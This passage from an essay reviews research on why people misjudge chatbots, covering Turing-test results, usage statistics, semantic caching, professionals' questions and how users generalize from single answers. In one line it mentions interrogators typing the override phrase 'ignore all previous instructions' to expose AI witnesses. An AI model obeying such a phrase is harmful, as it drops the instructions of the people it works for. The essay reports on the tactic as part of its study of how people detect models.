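Across both groups that had five-minute conversations, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in 73% of games, significantly more often than they chose the real human.

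Although they could ask anything, most interrogators made ordinary conversation. In 61% of games they used small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.)

Interrogators rarely said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but they were most often right when they did. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because so much text describes these things. This explanation fits the argument about familiar questions well and counts against French's expectation, at least for experiences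 that most people share.

This is only a correlation, however. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the strange remarks presented the models with something unfamiliar or whether better interrogators happened to make them. The students were more accurate overall and did better than the Prolific workers with all but one of the strategies, so some of the difference must come from the interrogators themselves.

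The scores are also a poor measure of how much a model can do. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it, although its knowledge was the same in both conditions. Interrogators who chose a witness because it lacked some piece of knowledge were unusually accurate, so a model could lose by knowing too much, like the Shakespeare expert of 1991. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The result therefore supports the claim that people ask familiar questions and shows that they misjudge who is answering, but it can't show that they overrate a system's competence.

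The interrogators might have done better even with the same questions. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of these conversations to automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, picked the human conversation in 89% of pairs using only the witnesses' messages, while the original interrogators had been right in 55%. The replies contained enough evidence to separate most of the models from people, but the interrogators didn't recognise it. This is an unusual form of the inability to check, the second half of premise 3.

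GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, whose replies don't resemble a language model's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time, but the persona misled them much as it misled people. Opus was right in 96% of games with models that had no persona, but in only 59% of games with models that had one.

### More time and less familiar ground

Short trials do not seem to be the main problem, because interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 and LLaMa in 15-minute games, where they exchanged nearly three times as many messages. The extra time may have helped a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's share fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%, but there were so few games that each fall could be due to chance.

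Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests with no time limit. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of those with a model. The players in the game had no second witness for comparison, and the ten tests used an older model than the recent experiments, so differences in time alone don't explain the results.

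*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), a study from Finland, is the most direct test of whether unfamiliar material makes a model easier to detect. Segersven and Henttonen predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because training text contains much less Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Judges could ask anything for as long as they wanted, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model wrote its own instructions for playing a human.

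It passed, with 17 of 36 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, but the result does not support the prediction. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they assumed that colloquial Finnish came from a person. They did somewhat better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, and perhaps when they tested known limitations of language models.

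Finnish may be familiar enough. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could reproduce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers write less about these than people write about love or the weather, and other climbers are well placed to notice what is missing. Machines have also been easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, but a voice provides clues unrelated to the subject of conversation.

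### Does the crocodile still count?

Current chatbots say that a crocodile could not run a steeplechase, and explain why. Language models began to do well on Winograd schemas earlier. No program came near human performance in a 2016 contest, but within a few years language models with extra training on similar questions were getting more than 90% right. In *The Winograd Schemas from Hell*, Cozman and Munhoz accept that the best systems perform close to the human level and look for ways to write harder schemas.

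One reply is that these questions are no longer unexpected. Levesque's essay contains the answer to the crocodile question, many people have discussed it since, and researchers have published the schemas too. A model that answers them now could be repeating answers from its training data, so its success doesn't show how it handles new questions.

That reply works for the examples but not for other questions of the same kind. Pairing 1,000 animals with 1,000 human activities gives a million questions like the crocodile one. Almost none have appeared in print, and nobody could have written all the answers in advance. A model that can answer why a hedgehog would make a poor lifeguard must be combining what it has learned about hedgehogs and lifeguards. Models have also solved new mathematics problems, which are far harder. If the argument is that a system trained on text must fail whenever nobody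 has written down the answer, it is false.

This does not rule out the weaker claim that models are less accurate on unfamiliar questions. A defender can say that commonsense questions about animals have become familiar, while questions about a climber's fear or a botanist's mosses are still unfamiliar. But the claim can't be tested if its defenders call a question familiar only after a model has answered it. They have to say beforehand which questions models should do worse on, as Segersven and Henttonen did, and accept the result if the prediction fails.

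Moving the boundary also changes how wrong the lay user is. In the invented example from the start of the argument, the system got 50% of unfamiliar questions right, and the lay user and the specialist saw accuracies 25.9 percentage points apart. If the system improved to 90% on those questions and nothing else changed, the lay user would see 96.7% and the specialist 92.8%. The gap would be less than four points, even though they would still be asking very different questions.

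## What people ask chatbots, and what professionals ask

In the invented example, 95% of the lay user's questions were familiar. Companies don't publish this figure for real users, but several have sorted their users' messages by topic. These records help show whether everyday questions cluster, as premise 1 requires, although a question's topic is only a rough guide to its familiarity.

The largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), drew on 1.5 million conversations from personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. GPT-5 assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read the messages, to protect privacy. The researchers checked GPT-5's labeling against people's labels for a set of public chats.

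Three groups of topics accounted for nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and workout plans, made up 28.3% of messages. Writing made up 28.1%, and seeking information, including recipes and product searches, 21.3%. Computer programming made up only 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%.

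These shares fit someone who asks for a soup recipe, a cover letter and the causes of the First World War. Tutoring alone accounted for 10.2% of messages, and most schoolwork covers subjects with many textbooks. But the "specific information" category would include both the question about the war and the botanist's question about mosses, so the shares don't show what fraction of questions is familiar.

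Writing requests are even harder to classify. In more than half of the writing messages, people gave ChatGPT a text to edit, critique or translate. The user may be the only person who has seen the text, and no source contains the right reply, but the request takes a familiar form. Someone who asks for edits can check whether the result still says what they meant, while someone who asks for a translation often can't read it.

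### How the mix varies

OpenAI has since published figures by country. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that requests to create, find or analyse images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reported that coding questions were nearly three times as common in India as in the median country, and education questions nearly twice as common.

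All these figures cover accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that they leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. People who ask specialised questions at work may do so mainly through the excluded products.

Users of other chatbots ask for different things. Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by job task, using a US government catalogue of thousands of tasks. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of use in February 2026. That is several times its share in the ChatGPT study. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website and 32% of traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model.

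By February, the ten tasks' share of conversations on the Claude website had fallen to 19%. Anthropic (2026) attributed part of the fall to programmers moving from the website to Claude Code, which splits each job into many small requests. Anthropic's system labels these requests as distinct tasks, so the measured variety of use depends partly on how software divides the work. It also depends on how broad the categories are. Three broad groups of topics account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages and ten narrow tasks account for 19% of Claude conversations, but people could be using both chatbots in much the same way.

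Outside researchers can read some conversations in WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to a chatbot and agreed to share their chats. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) examined 37,845 of its Australian conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. Most were related to work, unlike in OpenAI's global figures, and translation was the most common category. The difference is partly because Ma and colleagues counted academic requests as work, and probably also because of how people came to the service.

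Public collections of chatbot conversations are large but not necessarily representative. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) combined 4.30 million conversations from WildChat, from a site for comparing models, and from chats that users had shared through public links. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, but the share varied sharply between sources. Zu warns against treating any of these shares as an estimate for all users.

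Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined the broad categories in more detail, using 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to share. All of the participants did paid online piecework, so they aren't representative of their countries. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, fairly close to OpenAI's global figure.

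The researchers then grouped the conversations by similarity, without using OpenAI's categories. They found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, Urdu–English translation in Pakistan, and health questions in India and Brazil. They note that OpenAI's category for seeking information can include anything from the meaning of a symptom to celebrity trivia or a point of law.

Local questions are a problem for premise 3. Ma and colleagues found that Australians often mentioned local regulators, laws and public services, which the web covers less thoroughly than the causes of the First World War. People without specialist training can therefore ask rare questions, and may notice a wrong answer because they live in the area. The strict division between lay users and domain experts is a simplification, since most people know more about their own town, job or hobby than a general source contains.

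### Using a cache to measure repetition

Topic shares don't show whether different people ask the same questions. Engineers have a practical reason to find out, because running a language model twice for the same request wastes money. Some use semantic caching, which stores each answer and reuses it when a new question is close enough to an old one.

A separate program first converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Biton and Friedman used lists of 384 numbers (*From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, 2026). The cache compares the new list with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the best match scores above a chosen threshold, called a hit, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache can store the new question and answer. The hit rate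 is the share of questions that produce a hit, and it rises when people repeat themselves or one another.

The hit rate also rises when the engineer lowers the similarity threshold. Biton and Friedman describe a similarity of 0.88 as suitable for near-duplicates, 0.75 for questions with the same meaning, and 0.60 for questions on broadly the same topic. They used 0.60 for their main results because it gave a hit rate of at least 10% on all nine datasets. (They state the limit as a distance of 0.9. For lists scaled to length 1, distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so this corresponds to a similarity of about 0.60.) At that threshold, the hit rate measures how often people return to a topic more than how often they repeat a question.

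### How often searches recur

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) measured repetition in 120,000 queries from a public log of web searches. Existing labels grouped queries with the same meaning, such as "city of baltimore real estate taxes" and "baltimore city real estate tax". About 30% of the queries had no match in the set.

This limits the hit rate of any cache. The first query in each group must go to the model because no answer is stored yet. If the remaining 70% of queries all came in pairs, half of them could reuse an answer, for a hit rate of 35%. Larger groups would bring the rate closer to 70%.

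A real cache does much worse, because it has to recognise a repeat without making too many mistakes. When Cui and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.97, the cache answered 23.2% of the searches, and at 0.99 it answered 8.6%. Their own system answered 6.9% when they allowed wrong stored answers for at most 1% of all queries. All three figures were measured on the same queries, so the differences come entirely from how strictly the cache defines a repeat.

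The 30% also suggests that roughly three in ten further searches would match none of the first 120,000. This forecast uses a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. If n₁ of n observations are of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about n₁/n. The estimate assumes that the queries are a random sample of searches and that the labels are right. Human reviewers were stricter than the labels about which queries meant the same thing, so the true share of new searches could be higher.

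How researchers assemble a set of queries can matter even more. Biton and Friedman also grouped 100,000 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real Bing searches. The groups averaged only 1.02 questions each, so there were about 98,000 groups and almost no repetition. Both sets contain real searches, but neither shows how often searches repeat in general.

### Repetition in chats

The first 100,000 prompts from WildChat fell into about 73,500 groups, with an average of 1.36 prompts per group. Much of this repetition came from individual users. Biton and Friedman observed that people often resubmitted the same prompt or a slightly reworded one, sometimes in several chats at once. Someone who tries a request three times adds two repeats to the count, but those repeats aren't evidence that different people ask the same things. Pairs of WildChat prompts chosen at random had an average similarity of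 only 0.05, so most had almost nothing in common.

Cui and colleagues report much higher hit rates for chat prompts than for searches, but their chat prompts include paraphrases that a language model wrote, so these rates are a poor guide to what people do.

The most useful evidence for the argument would be how often questions repeat in specialist fields. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "representative" cache hit rates of 55% for generating code, 12% for casual conversation, 10% for legal questions and 6% for medical ones, but doesn't describe where the data came from or how the rates were measured. The figures appear to support the idea that specialist questions are more varied, but they are better treated as assumptions.

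Two other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues write that the popularity of code questions falls as 1/rank^1.2 and that the top 10% of queries account for 45% of traffic. But if popularity fell at that rate across 1,000 different queries, the top 10% would account for about 83% of traffic, and their share would be even higher with more queries.

Even accurate hit rates would be ambiguous in these fields. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates for law and medicine partly to specialised vocabulary, and the low rate for financial data to prices that change before anyone can reuse an answer. Rates for code questions can instead be too high, because the questions use so few distinct words. With a loose threshold, a request to sort a list in descending order can count as a hit for an earlier request to sort it in ascending order.

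### Few topics, many questions

A few topics make up most of people's chatbot use, but the questions within each topic are extremely varied. How-to advice, for example, is one of the 24 topics in the ChatGPT study and accounts for about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. For *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 351,162 step-by-step procedures from 980,000 web pages. These include how to sell a share of a jointly owned flat and how to glaze nuts in a slow cooker. Some of the procedures probably overlap, but people could clearly ask hundreds of thousands of different how-to questions.

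LeCun's claim that people's questions are "very similar to each other" is plausible if it means that most requests belong to a modest number of types, and that a developer can train a model on examples of each type. The measurements don't support the stronger claim that developers could collect most of the exact questions and store the answers. In the test on searches, a cache limited to 1% wrong answers could answer only about 7% of queries. A bigger cache would do better, but chatbots give useful replies to far more than that, so they must be adapting what they learned from other examples.

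Low repetition neither contradicts nor confirms premise 1. A question that nobody repeats can still be familiar, like a request for a cover letter, and a cache doesn't distinguish a unique request of that kind from the botanist's question. A direct test would require comparing users' questions with the model's training text, which the usage studies don't do.

### What professionals ask

Scale, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, has compared the questions professionals ask with those other people ask. Its study, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), analysed 583,043 opening prompts that Scale's contributors sent between October 2024 and September 2025. Contributors could use leading models for free through Scale's own chat application, for both work and personal tasks. The researchers took each person's most recent job title from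 their CV and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professional groups. They also labelled the prompts automatically.

As expected, medical and legal professionals asked a much larger share of difficult questions in their own fields than non-experts did. The prediction was that doctors would ask about rare medical phenomena, while other people would ask how to recognise a common flu. Among medical professionals' prompts about medicine, 61.2% were rated highly difficult, as were 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about law. Software engineers also asked many difficult questions about technology, but the gap between them and other users was smaller.

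The study also reports which topics each group asked about unusually often. The table shows the share of questions on each topic that came from professionals in the field. The last column, calculated from these shares, compares how likely a professional's question in that field was to be about the topic with how likely another person's was.

| Topic | Share from professionals | Average for the field | Relatively more common among |
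|---|---|---|---|
| Treating severe psychiatric disorders | 24.2% | 11.0% | Professionals (2.6 times) |
| Surgery and recovery from it | 23.8% | 11.0% | Professionals (2.5 times) |
| Sleep and fatigue | 2.5% | 11.0% | Others (4.8 times) |
| Writing pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.6% | 3.7% | Professionals (5.1 times) |
| Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.5% | 3.7% | Others (2.5 times) |
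| Managing containers and server clusters | 50.0% | 30.4% | Professionals (2.3 times) |
| Building and running AI models | 18.9% | 30.4% | Others (1.9 times) |

For psychiatric treatment, the ratio of professionals' questions to other people's is 0.242 / 0.758. For all health questions, it is 0.110 / 0.890. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 2.6 and corrects for the much larger number of questions from people outside the profession.

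That larger number complicates premise 3. Although doctors and nurses asked about severe psychiatric disorders relatively often, about three quarters of the questions on the subject came from other people. About 83% of the requests for help with pleadings and other court documents came from people outside the legal professions. Some of these users may have been students, relatives of patients, or people representing themselves in court, and others may have been professionals whose most recent job was in a different field. Still, non-experts do ask specialist questions, and a person who asks for a legal brief but can't judge its quality is more exposed to the model's mistakes than someone who never asks.

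A model may rate a prompt as difficult because it contains technical terms, so some of the gap in difficulty ratings may reflect how doctors write rather than what they want to know. A difficult question can also be a common one, so the study shows that experts ask harder questions in their own field, but not that they ask rarer ones.

Scale's contributors aren't typical users either. They have access to many models and regularly get invitations to compare two replies side by side, which may encourage them to set harder problems than they would at home. Scale also has a commercial interest in the finding that different professions need different evaluations, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

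Medical professionals' 61.2% happens to be close to the 60% of unfamiliar questions in the invented specialist's mix, but it applies only to their questions about medicine. Only 34.5% of healthcare professionals' requests for knowledge were about health and medicine. If 61.2% of those were difficult, difficult medical questions made up 0.345 × 0.612, or about 21%, of all their requests for knowledge.

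Suppose those 21% were unfamiliar and the rest were familiar. In the invented example, the chatbot answers 97% of familiar questions correctly and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Such a professional would then get correct answers 87.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the lay user. The gap shrinks from nearly 26 points to less than 8. An expert who uses a chatbot for everything may therefore think almost as highly of it as anyone else does, unless they consider their own field separately.

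Professions also look more alike when the categories are broad. In the ChatGPT study, making decisions and solving problems ranked among the top two work activities for every occupation with enough data to compare. A lawyer and a nurse may both ask for help with a decision, and their requests differ only in what the decision is about.

### Why non-experts ask different questions

People outside a field have less reason to ask its specialised questions, since they don't run server clusters or plan operations. They may also be unable to think of them. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman had people learn to use a computer text editor from either an easy or a difficult manual. Beginners asked more questions about the easy manual, while people with some training asked more about the difficult one. The beginners had more to learn from the difficult manual, but didn't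 know enough to ask about it.

*Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe* (Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis, 2025) quotes Miyake and Norman's conclusion that a novice lacks "the proper framework within which to ask questions". To ask which of two mosses keeps its spore capsules through the winter, for example, the botanist has to know that mosses have capsules, that some lose them, and that these two species might differ. Someone without this knowledge is more likely to ask how to get rid of moss on a lawn.

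Freeman and colleagues at Google interviewed 26 people who often answer the public's questions, including doctors, lawyers, librarians and a hotel concierge. Many questions were too broad, such as which restaurant on the Las Vegas Strip was the best. Others were too narrow because the person had already settled on one possibility. A patient with a high white blood cell count asked about lymphoma, although the doctor thought other causes were much more likely. A prisoner asked whether he would win a new trial, but his lawyer thought he should first consider whether to risk one.

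Broad questions suit language models because a general answer is usually available and hard to fault. A narrow question can lead to a different failure. A patient who asks about lymphoma, for example, may get an accurate account of it and still be worried about the wrong disease. The sum for apparent accuracy would count that answer as correct, because it has no term for the question the person should have asked.

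The interviews were about conversations between people, but a chatbot can do some of what the experts did, such as asking what the person needs or mentioning that infections commonly raise the white blood cell count. The user may then ask about something they couldn't have raised at the start. People can also submit questions they couldn't have composed, by pasting in an error message, a contract or a laboratory report. This might help explain why the gap is smaller in software, where an error message often includes a full description of the technical problem, but Scale's study doesn't test this.

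The way people test ideas may also keep them asking about familiar subjects. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that people usually test an idea by trying cases in which they expect it to hold. They called this the positive test strategy. In a well-known experiment by Peter Wason, participants learn that 2, 4, 6 follows a rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two and propose 8, 10, 12, which does follow the rule. The actual rule is that the numbers must increase. Participants who propose only sets that go up by two will always hear yes and never discover that 1, 2, 3 also works.

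Klayman and Ha did not consider it irrational to test a rule by trying cases that fit it. This strategy fails in Wason's experiment because the participant's rule is narrower than the real one. If the participant's rule were too broad, one of these cases would eventually get a "no" and expose the mistake.

By the same reasoning, positive testing can lead people to underrate a chatbot, but it can't by itself explain why they overrate one. A person who believes that a chatbot is good only at letters and recipes, and tests it only on these, will never find out that it can also write software. A person who believes that it can answer anything should eventually discover its failures if they draw questions from the whole range of things they think it can do, but will miss them if nearly all their questions come from the familiar part of that range. Explaining why people overrate a chatbot therefore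 also requires the clustering in premise 1, which the lack of knowledge that Miyake and Norman described helps to explain.

People widen their use of chatbots over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new users and found that after six months they had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried, out of 53, and were sending 50% more messages a day. But the count of tasks is cumulative, so it would rise even for a person whose habits stayed the same. Someone who needs a translation twice a year may not ask for one in the first month, but will probably have done so by the sixth. The 53 categories are also too broad to show whether people moved on to less familiar questions. A user who goes from recipes to cover letters has tried a new kind of task, but models have plenty of text to learn from on both.

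## How people judge a model from a few answers

People give a chatbot the tasks they expect it to do well, so its earlier answers affect what they ask it next. Vafa and colleagues built this into the sum for apparent accuracy. They replaced the fixed question mix p(x) with h(x|f), the mix a person chooses for a particular model f:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

As before, t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model now affects the sum in two ways, through its answers and through people's beliefs about which questions it can handle. A better model can therefore lead people to ask it questions that it gets wrong.

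### A better model that does worse in use

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question.

A user of the first model soon discovers its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem assumes that it can do the simpler kind too, as a person could, and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model answers 100 and gets them all right. The second answers 300 and gets 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 67%.

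The second user still has twice as many right answers. Whether that user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts c, the first user gains 100 and the second gains 200 − 100c, so the second is worse off when c is greater than 1. A user who knew about the gap would gain 200.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the better one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof doesn't show that real people choose questions this badly. That depends on how they generalize from the answers they see.

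### What one answer changes

To measure this, the researchers surveyed people on Prolific. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and ranged from law and chemistry to working out which footballers had swapped positions.

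In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed no beliefs. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 judgments in total.

BERT learned to predict fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it ranked the first higher about 81% of the time. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time, and a prediction based only on whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalizations are therefore fairly regular and depend on what the questions are about. For example, BERT predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect people's beliefs about the model's arithmetic.

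Wrong answers had more effect on people's beliefs than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a changed belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This counts against premise 4, the claim that people infer a general ability from good answers. One good soup recipe probably won't convince anyone that a chatbot knows about mosses.

But users see far more successes than mistakes. In the invented example from the start of the argument, about 1.6 of every 100 answers look wrong to the lay user. Multiplying by the predicted chances of a belief change gives 0.7 changes from apparent errors and 31 from apparent successes. For the specialist, who recognises every error, the figures are 14 and 22. These figures count how often beliefs change, not how far, but they show that the greater effect of errors can't protect a user who rarely notices them.

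People may also start with a general impression of the whole system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is compatible with the survey if people start with such an impression and a single answer seldom changes it.

### Scoring models by people's expectations

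Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match their performance. For each pair of questions, a model scored well if it was right when people would expect it to be right, or wrong when they would expect it to be wrong. They varied how heavily mistakes counted. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right is treating a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a right one is good. The table shows four models' scores at different thresholds, where higher is better.

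| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best of the eight models when mistakes counted for little, and worst at the 99% threshold, where the much weaker Alpaca came first. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and is roughly people's average doubt that the model would answer them correctly. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would give it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca.

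The difference is very small and comes from only 500 question pairs, so it could be due to chance. For this last step, the researchers used BERT's predictions of how people would react rather than beliefs that people reported. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes on these benchmarks.

Any strong model is likely to have some such effect, though. If a model is usually right, a person who sees a random answer from it will probably see a correct one. Their confidence in the model then rises, even on the questions it gets wrong.

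### Mistaking human difficulty for AI difficulty

Later experiments measured people's beliefs and choices directly. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people expect an AI system to struggle with the same tasks that people do, and call this human projection. Someone who thinks this way will treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence against it.

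One experiment used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on those problems, though the effect was about half as strong as when other participants predicted a human's performance. After seeing one result, participants reacted more to a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and more to a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

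This matters for premise 4 because a hard question can still be a familiar one. A user who assumes that questions hard for people are also hard for the model will find a good answer to such a question especially impressive, although it is weak evidence of how well the model answers rare questions.

People also tend to judge AI systems by what a human would do in other settings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their predictions were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants lowered their rating of a vision system by about 30 points when it missed a person near the track, even one who was barely visible. They took off about 12 more points if a human would have spotted the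 person easily.

It is less clear that projection changes what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

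### When people underrate a model

The bids in that experiment were also low. A participant who expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten would break even on average by paying 45 cents, but people who had seen nine successes in ten bid only 27 cents. Those who had seen five successes bid 21 cents, when the break-even price was 25. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to describe the diagrams to the tool themselves and may have doubted their descriptions. But the bids differed by only 6 cents while the break-even prices differed by 20, so the people who had seen the better tool undervalued it most.

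Dreyfuss and Raux found a clearer case with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

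Of the participants who saw the odder mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it. A few strange errors put people off a good system, since parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

People distrusted programs in this way before chatbots existed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. It also describes 2019 research, including field studies with more than 56,000 people, in which consumers gave less weight to a program's advice on matters they considered subjective.

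These results limit the argument about familiar questions, because a user who asks mostly easy questions can still underestimate a model. They suggest that this happens when the model's mistakes are obvious. In most of these experiments, the researchers pointed out the mistakes or anyone could see them, whereas chatbot users often have to find mistakes themselves.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

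In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

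Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers on it.

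Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, but the mix of questions may have misled them. The researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. People used to asking chatbots everyday questions had good reason to expect a higher score. How well participants told right answers from wrong ones is stronger evidence, because someone who is equally overconfident about every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

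In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking for more detail may therefore raise a user's confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The wording of the explanations also strongly affected participants, who were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's probabilities, people's judgments improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. When participants in these experiments rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, and would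 have been right 39% of the time if they had accepted it.

### Lay readers and medical answers

Studies of medical advice differ on how many errors lay readers catch. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer patients' questions from an online health service, and four physicians judged the accuracy of its answers. Lay readers, who didn't know the source, called 95% of the more accurate GPT-3 answers valid, but also 87% of the less accurate ones. They called only 81% of the answers written by the service's doctors valid, though some of those were curt or garbled.

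Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a much more encouraging result. They showed 115 adults 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. The share who accepted an inaccurate reply ranged from 11% for one about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision. Age, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference.

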